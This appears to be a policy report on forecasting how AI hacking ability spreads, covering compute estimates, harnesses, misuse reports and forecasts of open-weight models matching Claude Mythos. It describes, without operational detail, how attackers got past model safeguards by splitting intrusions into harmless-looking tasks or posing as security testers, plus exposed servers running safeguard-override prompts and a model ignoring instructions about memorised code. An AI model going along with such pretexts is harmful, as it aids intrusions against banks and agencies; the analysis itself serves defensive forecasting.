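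Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of chip use by five leading developers in September 2026, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It has also found that much of the world's AI computing capacity goes to work outside the top laboratories. Some of that capacity could in principle be used to train a rival model, so a count limited to current frontier developers would miss potential newcomers.

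Large data centres are hard to hide, so they are one of the few indicators an outsider can check. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings to estimate how much heat these could remove, and from that how much power the computers could draw. Blurred fans and water vapour above the cooling towers showed which buildings were running. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

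The result was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. One 910C does about 76% of the work of an Nvidia H100, so Horinger is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, or 3% to 12% counting only the uncertainty in the Horinger figure.

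If training could use every chip equally well, a run that took one month at Colossus 2 would take 14 months at Horinger. But a finished model such as K3 can run on a single server of eight B300s, which is equivalent to about 20 H100s, and Horinger has roughly the capacity of 4,000 such servers. A site too small to train a frontier model quickly could therefore still run a very large number of attacks.

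Horinger holds only part of China's computing capacity. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centres may match or slightly exceed it. DeepSeek also reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that about 76,000 of the same chips will add the equivalent of 37,000 H100s at Horinger by early 2028. At the same ratio, DeepSeek's planned chips would be equivalent to about 78,000 H100s, close to Horinger's current capacity.

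China's supply of AI chips may stay small for years. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory these chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these would put Huawei's output of computing power at about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11%.

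But Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which a count of chips on Chinese soil leaves out. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that US rules don't limit how much computing power a customer can rent remotely, and that nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much Chinese customers use. The gap in chips also doesn't translate directly into a gap in capability. Moonshot released K3, which did well on general benchmarks, when the largest Chinese data centres were a small fraction of the size of the largest American one.

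### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

The cost of training a model to a given level falls every year. It might seem to follow that small developers will catch up with large ones, but Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this need not happen. In their model, an investment of *i* dollars buys *f*ₕ(*i*) operations on the available hardware, and the available algorithms turn these into performance *p*:

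*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

When hardware or algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same improvement lets every actor get more performance for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore reach each new capability first, and have more advanced ones by the time others can afford it.

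A simple version of the model gives the length of the wait. Suppose the leader spends *R* times as much as a follower, both keep their budgets constant, and the cost of any given capability falls by a factor of *k* each year. The follower can then afford the capability after

wait = ln(*R*) / ln(*k*) years.

Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and that better image-recognition algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months. Together these rates make *k* about 3.6, which fits one of their examples, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. At this value of *k*, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget waits 3.6 years. If the leader doubles its spending and the follower doesn't, the wait for the next capability grows to 4.1 years.

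These rates come mostly from image recognition. The formula also assumes that everyone benefits equally from new techniques, but leading developers increasingly keep their methods secret. The leaders' advantage can also disappear where better performance stops being useful. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little for a richer developer to gain.

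A lead in AI capability protects the public only if defenders can use it. A developer with a better model may find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But Pilz and colleagues point out that even a much better model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Some dangerous biological tools may also need little computing power to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, so a government that monitored only the largest training runs would miss a tool of that size.

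The multi-year waits apply to actors who train their own models. Open-weight models have recently matched the hacking ability of closed ones within months, because one well-funded developer can train a model and release it to everyone. Training costs therefore help estimate how many developers could release such a model, but they are little help in predicting how long a criminal group will have to wait for one.

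### Skill and the harness

Much of the skill needed to run a model is now built into software, so operators can benefit from the developers' work without having to understand it. On the day K3 was released, vLLM published a ready-made command for starting it, along with an add-on that roughly tripled its speed for a single user. An outside programmer improved part of the code, and vLLM's developers tested the change and added it within a day.

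Training depends more on people. Pilz and colleagues note that having many processors doesn't guarantee a powerful model, because coordinating a big training run is difficult engineering. They also think that methods companies no longer publish spread mainly when employees change jobs. Tracking researchers' moves between laboratories might therefore be a useful indicator of who can build models, though it would miss knowledge passed on privately.

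A good harness can make up for a weaker model. In 2024 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, repeated tests in which Meta had found language models to be poor at exploiting flaws. The team gave the models a harness with a debugger and tools to browse the code and run their own programs, and allowed them several independent attempts. The best score rose from 5% to 100% on one set of tests and from 24% to 76% on a harder set. Since 5% had been the best result of any model Meta tried on the first set, the harness made more difference there than the choice of model.

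Improving a harness can also be cheap. In 2025 Boyi Wei and colleagues at Princeton tried several ways to make an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters a better hacking agent, such as letting it revise its own instructions. With eight hours on one H100, they raised its score on a set of fairly easy hacking puzzles by more than 40%. At Hyperstack's price of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $16.

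Both tests used models that are now old, and newer ones may need less help. Moonshot's own results for K3 suggest that the choice between good harnesses matters little. K3 scored 67.5% on one software benchmark with Moonshot's harness and 67.3% with a different one. On another benchmark, which includes some security tasks, it scored 72.9% with Moonshot's harness and 73.7% with Anthropic's. The large gains seem to come from replacing a poor harness with a competent one, and competent ones are easy to get.

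This weakens any forecast that treats a model's capability as fixed at release. A model that can't find a kind of flaw in July might find it in October because someone has published a better harness. Download counts and capability lags based on the July test wouldn't reflect the improvement, but retesting old models with new harnesses would detect it.

### What happened when analysts scored nuclear capacity

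Political scientists have long tried to measure which countries could build nuclear weapons, an ability they call nuclear latency. In 2007 Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke published an index that added up seven components, including uranium deposits, electricity production and various kinds of engineers. Some components relied on remote proxies. For example, Jo and Gartzke inferred expertise in electronics and explosives from whether a country made cars and radios or televisions. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach later recorded plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium instead, which are much closer to what a bomb requires.

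In 2010 the political scientist Jacques Hymans used Adcock and Collier's scheme for judging measurements to examine how researchers decide that a country has become a nuclear weapon state. The traditional sign was a first nuclear test, but some analysts had begun to use an earlier sign, having enough nuclear material for one bomb. International inspectors call this amount a "significant quantity" and set it at 8 kilograms for plutonium. Hymans accepted that tests were an imperfect indicator but argued that replacing them with quantities of material would be a serious mistake.

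Counting nuclear material can overstate the spread of weapons. Japan keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, about a thousand significant quantities, and has no bomb. Counting tests can understate it, since South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them without ever carrying out a confirmed test. The date a country acquires material is an early indicator, but the country may never build a weapon. The date of its first test is firmer evidence, but that test may come too late or never happen.

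Counting AI hardware, like counting plutonium, doesn't measure intent, and in one way the problem is worse for AI. A country rarely builds an enrichment plant without some interest in nuclear technology, so the plant narrows the list of suspects. A hospital, a software company or a gang could each rent eight B300s. Around 30 countries have at some point had plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and ten have built nuclear weapons. The share of capable actors who intend serious harm is probably far smaller for AI, so a list of everyone with the hardware would consist almost entirely of harmless users.

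### When capacity gives a warning

Information about hardware, money and skill is more useful for ruling actors out than for identifying dangerous ones. A government can be fairly confident that a small gang won't train its own frontier model next year, because the gang can't buy or rent a data centre unnoticed. It should be much less confident that the gang won't run a model someone else trained, because the number of processors a group owns barely matters if it can rent a server or pay a few dollars for each attack.

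Hardware also doesn't show which capability an actor has. The same chips can run a hacking model, a translation service or a weather forecast. Satellite images of moving cooling fans suggest that computers are running, but they don't show what the computers are being used for.

Construction gives an early warning for training. Workers started clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was operating 20 months later, by June 2025. A new capability can spread much faster than that to anyone with a rented server, so warnings about use have to come from prices and model sizes. A forecaster could record the hourly cost of the cheapest setup that runs a model adequate for the task of concern. That cost can fall suddenly when someone releases a smaller model, even if chip prices don't change. Rental prices alone would have shown no such fall for K3 in 2026, since 32 H100s cost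 slightly more at Spheron in November than they had at Hyperstack in July.

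## What can be learned from observed use and misuse?

Records of what people actually do with AI models are the most direct evidence of diffusion, because many people who could rent a server and run a hacking model never will. But each observer has only some of these records. A developer sees requests to its own service, while a security company sees break-ins at its clients and anything attackers leave exposed. Nobody routinely sees what people do with models they run on their own machines.

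### Ordinary use on one platform

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), the largest public study of use, covers more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, which forwards users' requests to many different models. The researchers could see which model each customer chose, when, how many tokens the request used, and the customer's billing country, but not the text of the requests. OpenRouter used a Google text classifier to sort about 0.25% of requests into categories based on their first 1,000 characters. These requests came only from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount.

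Open-weight models grew to about a third of all tokens by late 2025. The share of Chinese open-weight models rose from a weekly low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. About 52% of open-weight tokens went to role-play, a category that includes storytelling, games and adult content, and only 15–20% went to programming, so most of the growth in open-weight use did not indicate growth in technical use. Chinese models had more technical use, with 39% of their tokens in programming and technology and 33% in role-play.

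Token counts also depend on both the number of requests and their length. The average request more than tripled in length between late 2023 and late 2025, so total tokens could have tripled with no increase in requests. Requests about code are several times longer than others, which makes role-play's lead more striking.

Ranking models by the tokens they process on OpenRouter gives different results from ranking them by downloads. DeepSeek's models handled 14.4 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025 and Qwen's 5.6 trillion, although developers download Qwen's small models in enormous numbers. This may be partly because people tend to run small models on their own computers, and OpenRouter's data, as Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge, don't include that use. However, token counts respond to new models faster than download rankings do. Some new open-weight models gained a substantial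 share of OpenRouter's traffic within weeks of their release.

None of this helps much with finding attackers. The classifier has no category for hacking, so it would probably label a request to break into a bank's systems as programming or technology. Criminals also have little reason to share their data for a discount.

### Servers left open to the internet

Some private use becomes visible by accident. Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. Normally only that computer can reach the model, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a joint search with Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 175,108 Ollama servers exposed this way in 130 countries over 293 days.

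The number of servers in steady use is much smaller than the total. The scans detected 36% of the servers only once. They detected about 23,000 servers (13%) more than 100 times, and these accounted for 76% of all detections. If the scans identified servers by internet address, the total may also count some home computers several times, because their internet addresses often change.

Most of these servers ran compressed models from the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3 has. At least 201 servers, about 0.1%, used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. SentinelLABS treats this as a minimum because many servers don't expose their instructions.

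The exposed servers give attackers another route to a model. Many don't require a password, so a stranger can send requests and the owner pays for the electricity. Nearly half could also call tools, such as programs that run code. An attacker who used one wouldn't need an account, their own processors or a downloaded model, though the small models available would limit what they could do.

The scan measures private use only among people who exposed their servers, deliberately or by mistake. A competent criminal group would keep the default setting and never appear in the scan.

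### What American companies told Congress

Governments can also ask companies which models they use. In April 2026, the US House select committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Their report, published in November, concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

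Common measures of AI adoption can miss heavy use of a model. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for this, so sales figures don't reflect it. It may also barely affect download counts, the number of derivative models or Microsoft's AI user share.

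DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Even a company's own records may be incomplete, because a supplier can rename a model and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Such a list would make legitimate use easier to count.

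Evidence from three companies can't show how common the practice is, and the two Republican chairmen who led the investigation want to restrict the practice. The details are still useful to forecasters because they show that a company can use a model heavily with little effect on the public indicators. A criminal group could do the same, and it wouldn't give investigators documents if they asked.

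### What a developer can detect

The developer of a closed model can inspect the requests users send to it. Automated classifiers flag suspicious requests, and investigators then look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or a long series of requests about the same victim. Anthropic used both methods to identify 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The number of groups involved may be smaller, since one group can hold many accounts, and a ban doesn't show that an attack succeeded.

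Similar reports from OpenAI and Google show how misuse has changed. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft described five state-linked groups that had used OpenAI's models mainly for research, translation and simple coding. In November 2025, Google's analysts described malware that gets instructions from a model while running. In one case, the Russian state group APT28 had used such malware in Ukraine with an open-weight Qwen model hosted on Hugging Face.

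The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to target about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

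The attackers built a harness that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Each job looked legitimate on its own. They also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The deception worked for a while, but the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

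Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. If humans did only 10–20%, the same staff could in principle handle five to ten times as many intrusions. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes invented results, including passwords that didn't work, and the attackers had to check everything.

The campaign is good evidence that AI let a capable group work on a larger scale. It is weaker evidence that the group gained a new ability, because it relied mostly on ordinary security tools that anyone can download. Anthropic also suggests that less experienced groups could now run such attacks. That may be right, but this group was well funded and professional, so its success doesn't show what a novice could do.

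### Who was misusing models in 2026?

According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's next major report, from September 2026, describes Chinese undergraduates who ran an "exploit foundry", break-ins by affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters, and a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations. Anthropic concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. The undergraduates are better evidence for this than the 2025 campaign, though students who set out to produce exploits may already have been skilled. Showing that the advantage has gone would require comparing how often state hackers and lone criminals succeed against similar targets.

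Two other campaigns came to light without a report from a model's developer. Thenote.app's *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* reports that in June 2026, researchers at the security company Hunt.io found an active intrusion campaign while following servers linked to known malware. Deepwatch describes what appears to be the same campaign, against government systems, suppliers and financial institutions in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. The attackers, whom analysts suspect of working for the Chinese state, used DeepSeek V4-Pro to plan and Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding harness, to carry out commands. V4-Pro had done worse in AISI's simulated network than a closed model that was seven months older, but it was evidently still useful to attackers with a good harness and their own expertise.

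The other campaign hit South Korean banks and other financial firms in late September and October. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) links it to ARTEX, a Chinese tool that uses AI to test networks for weaknesses. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the attacker ran ARTEX mainly with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in separate Claude Code sessions. Shinhan Bank said that the attack affected about 25,000 of its customers.

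CrowdStrike could describe the attacker's methods in detail because the attacker had left folders of session histories and settings open on the internet. In one session, the attacker asked for help with a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong province, but first entered a birth date that would make the person 19. Nobody has verified the details, and the police haven't ruled out an organised group.

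*South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said AI had made it possible to hack easily without specialised skills. The bank attacks are uncertain evidence of that, because the attacker was a trained specialist if the CV is genuine, and of unknown skill if it isn't. The open folders suggest the attacker was careless, but not necessarily unskilled.

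Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's assessment that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. Access through a reseller doesn't show up in download counts and requires no special hardware. The mention of Claude Code can also mislead, because Claude Code can work with other companies' models. Anthropic may have received none of the requests in the sessions that used GLM-5.3 and Grok.

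| Campaign | Suspected attacker | Models | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 organisations, 2025 | Chinese state group | Claude | The developer's monitoring |
| "Exploit foundry", 2026 | Chinese undergraduates | Claude | The developer's monitoring |
| Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, 2026 | Chinese state operators | DeepSeek V4-Pro, with Claude Code | Researchers following malware servers |
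| South Korean financial firms, 2026 | Unknown Chinese speaker, possibly acting alone | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6 | Folders left open by the attacker |

### Talk on criminal forums

Criminals' conversations can provide evidence much sooner. About a week after Z.AI released GLM-5.2, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with attacks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Some found they only had to tell the model that they wanted to protect their own company.

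Forum posts show interest, which takes little effort to express. A hundred posts could come from one capable gang, a hundred beginners or a few people selling something. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, and skilled groups to keep quiet. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that many of the AI-generated exploits and malicious programs found in real attacks weren't very good, and that most criminals didn't yet have the skill to use AI on the scale they wanted.

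Sales on these forums can fall as a capability spreads. Criminals have been buying custom malicious models, stolen accounts and prompts that get around safeguards. A ransomware analyst told Axios that once a strong open-weight model is available, they can make their own versions instead of buying them. Someone who counted only advertisements might then wrongly conclude that demand for criminal AI was shrinking.

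Forum talk is most useful for deciding what to test. If criminals say that a certain prompt makes GLM-5.2 write working exploits, a researcher can check the claim within hours.

### How reports can rise while misuse falls

The number of reported cases depends on how much misuse there is, how much of it takes place where someone is watching, and how much of that the observers catch:

reports = misuse campaigns × share on monitored services × share detected

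Changes in the last two can easily hide a change in the first. The table compares an invented first year with two possible second years.

| | First year | Second year: better detection | Second year: move to private models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse campaigns | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 |
| Share on monitored services | 80% | 80% | 25% |
| Share of those detected | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Reported campaigns | 40 | 96 | 20 |

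If detection improves, reports more than double even though misuse falls by 40%. If attackers move to private models instead, reports halve even though misuse rises by 60%. In both cases, a government that relied on the reports would be wrong about whether misuse was rising or falling.

Both changes are realistic. Anthropic updated its classifiers after studying the 832 banned accounts, so it should now catch some activity that it previously missed. Open-weight models have the opposite effect, since their developers can't monitor private use. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) explains that investigators also struggle to connect an attack to a particular open-weight model. Attackers whom a developer has already banned are the most likely to switch to these models.

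The number of reported cases also depends on what companies choose to publish. An index of threat reports at the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE lists one group under Anthropic's November 2025 report and 37 under its September 2026 report. The first report covered a single campaign, while the second covered Anthropic's work from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud and surveillance, so the counts don't mean that misuse rose 37-fold. According to WDBO, Anthropic warned that the cases "aren't typical misuse" because it had picked the most notable and novel ones.

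The South Korean case shows how a count can grow as people look harder. On October 6, the reported number of affected institutions was at least seven. Eight days later it was 16, according to Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. Regulators had meanwhile reviewed 555 firms. The increase may reflect new attacks, the discovery of earlier ones, or both, and the total doesn't show which.

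Developers could make their misuse figures more informative. A developer that improves its classifiers could keep running the old ones for a while and publish both counts, so that readers could tell a change in misuse from a change in detection. It could also hire people to simulate attacks on its service and report how many it catches.

Comparing two observers' lists can also help estimate roughly how many cases both have missed. Suppose a developer finds 40 campaigns on its service, a security company independently finds 30, and 6 are on both lists. The developer caught a fifth of the security company's cases. If it also caught a fifth of all cases, there were about 200 in total. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if careless attackers are more likely to appear on both lists, and it leaves out the use of private models, which the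 developer cannot observe. Companies would also have to share details of individual cases, which they often keep confidential.

### The best confirmation comes last

Confirmed misuse shows that a dangerous actor has a model and uses it, which data on downloads and hardware can't establish. It often also reveals something about the actor, such as its language or likely sponsor. It is less reliable evidence of the model's capability, because an attack that used AI might have succeeded without it. South Korean regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they reviewed, so an attacker there may not have needed a very strong model.

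Misuse is also the last evidence to arrive, because an actor has to get a model, decide to use it and attack someone, and then somebody has to notice the attack and publish. CrowdStrike published its findings about a week after the bank attacks became public. Anthropic took about two months to disclose the 2025 campaign, and some cases in its September 2026 report may have been nine months old. A forecaster should therefore record the date of the attack instead of the date of the report. Even the attack date only shows that the attacker had the capability by then, and they could have gained it a month or a year earlier.

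The delay before misuse is observed may be tolerable for hacking, because early attacks usually do limited damage and defenders can learn from them. For biological weapons, the first confirmed use could be catastrophic. Blocked attempts are the closest substitute for evidence of actual use, and Anthropic's September report includes some biological misuse. But a developer can only block attempts on its own service, so a lack of such reports is weak evidence that no one is misusing an open-weight model at home.

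## How well did the indicators predict the spread of Claude Mythos-level hacking ability?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and limited access to it because of its hacking ability. Four months later, the Chinese company Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that plausibly matches it. Between the two announcements, several people forecast when others would catch up, so we can compare their forecasts with what happened.

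### What was new in April

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders of important software access to Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million of free use. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, report that Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it.

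An attacker needs to find a flaw and turn it into a working exploit. Epoch AI concluded in June that Mythos Preview was a big advance in building exploits. On Epoch AI's hacking index, it was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was about three months ahead. Some commentators had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they looked at results from an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one defenders received.

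The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 major organisations, published serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also funded far more searching, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security company AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

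A rival that finds flaws as well as Mythos Preview may therefore be doing something older models could already do. How well it builds exploits is the better test of whether the new ability has spread.

### What forecasters expected

Anthropic warned on the day of the announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", but gave no date. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior official at AISI, said on June 4 that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. If that lag is counted from April 7, open models would match Claude Mythos between early September and early November.

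Later that month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told organisations to prepare. *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) summarised the warning as saying that such models were "only months away". This prediction is hard to score because almost any date in the following year would fit it.

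Others thought the gap had already closed. On June 26, Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had caught up with the frontier. GLM-5.2 had come out ten days earlier. Axios reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found it as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. SecureWorld's *Alert* said in its headline that GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding".

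AISI was more cautious, warning in July that the four-to-seven-month lag it had measured didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In November 2025 it had estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, which gave AISI reason to distrust its own trends.

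If open-weight models made the same jump as Mythos Preview after the lag AISI measured, they would match it between August and November 2026. If they improved at a steady pace instead, they would match it 3 to 13 months later, between November 2026 and December 2027, because Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was that far ahead of the trend.

### Did GLM-5.3 match Mythos Preview?

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and that every gain came from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after the initial, most expensive stage.

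In Z.AI's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop exploits had more than doubled (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Z.AI had trained the model to find flaws, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company hadn't intended it to improve so much at exploiting them.

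| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a working exploit (Anthropic) | 12% | 14% |
| ExploitBench (Z.AI for GLM-5.3, CAISI for Mythos Preview) | 54.4% | 57.2% |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | 160 | 165 |
| Runs that completed a multistage attack (Irregular's benchmark) | At most 23% | 29.2% |

The first result is the best evidence for a match because Anthropic tested both models, though Anthropic has an interest in showing that open-weight rivals are dangerous. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) gives the success rates as percentages. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the counts, which are 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, a difference that small could easily be chance. GLM-5.3's true success rate could be anywhere from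 about six percentage points lower than Mythos Preview's to three points higher.

The ExploitBench comparison is weaker because the scores come from different testers. Z.AI's figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are close to the official ones, which suggests that its scores are comparable. But Z.AI also lists 78.0% for Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, which CAISI scored at 57.2%. Anthropic called Mythos 5 only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so CAISI's score may be too low.

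GLM-5.3 was probably behind Mythos Preview on long attacks. It completed 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, so its average success rate was at most 3/13, or 23%. Epoch AI lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Irregular may have changed the scenarios between tests, though, since it gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only ten.

Tests of finding flaws don't settle the question. GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws, but Epoch AI considers that benchmark nearly saturated. GLM-5.3 may also find some flaws because it memorized the code in training. Pogorelec reports that when Irregular explicitly told the model not to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers.

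Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made a stronger claim than this evidence supports when he wrote in early October that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos "by all measures". Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on hacking seems to contradict him. Six to seven months before August is January or February, so the estimate would put GLM-5.3 level with the best models from then, which came before Mythos Preview.

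Most of that contradiction comes from the starting date. Epoch AI counts back from October and arrives at March or April. GLM-5.3 is still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. The best score rose 14 points in the seven months from March to October, and at that pace a five-point gain takes about two and a half months.

CAISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American trend, but this doesn't prove that it matched Mythos Preview either. Mythos Preview was well above the trend, so a model could reach the trend's late-April level and still be weaker than Mythos Preview.

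Overall, GLM-5.3 was close enough to Claude Mythos at building exploits that attackers and defenders would have struggled to notice the difference, but it was worse at completing long attacks. An attacker with some skill can take over when the model gets stuck, so this weakness mainly limits novices.

### How the forecasts did

Measured by exploit-building, the ability took 143 days (4.7 months) to reach an open-weight model, assuming the weights came out on August 28, two weeks after the announcement.

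| Forecast | Date of a match | Result for exploit-building |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 had already caught up (June) | By June | About two months too early |
| Strait's five to seven months, counted from April 7 | September 7 to November 7 | Ten days too late |
| AISI's measured lag, applied despite its warning | August 7 to November 7 | Correct |
| Steady pace, plus Mythos Preview's lead over the trend | November 2026 to December 2027 | Too late |

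A simple lag predicted the spread well here, even though AISI had good reasons not to rely on it. On Epoch AI's index, though, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview when Epoch AI published its scores in October, and the steady-pace forecast was still possible. One case is not enough to show which method is better in general.

The lag plausibly didn't grow after such a jump because Z.AI already had a strong base model. It added most of the missing ability with post-training in the 59 days between GLM-5.2's release and GLM-5.3's announcement. If Mythos Preview's advantage had depended on a much larger initial training run, Z.AI would have needed more processors and probably more time. Forecasters could ask whether any new jump depends on such a run, though a closed model's developer rarely publishes enough to answer that.

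All of these dates are for open-weight models, but a second closed model reached Mythos-level hacking ability sooner. By June 23, OpenAI had released a stronger and more permissive version of GPT-5.5-Cyber that beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). That was 77 days after Anthropic's announcement. A group able to access OpenAI's model, perhaps through a compromised customer, could have had this ability in June.

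### What the other indicators showed before August

Download counts did not predict the spread, because neither Mythos Preview nor GLM-5.3 had public weights before Z.AI's release. Downloads of GLM-5.2 rose, but forecasters could not infer from this how well its successor would hack. They could at least have taken the rise as a reason to watch Z.AI.

Z.AI made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, so a family tree of models would count it as one more descendant, the same as a compressed copy or a version tuned for writing fiction. 10a Labs' count of uncensored models ends in March, before Mythos Preview, and a newer count might also have missed the spread of Mythos-level hacking ability, because attackers had little need for a modified version of GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests, and it refused none of Irregular's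 tasks.

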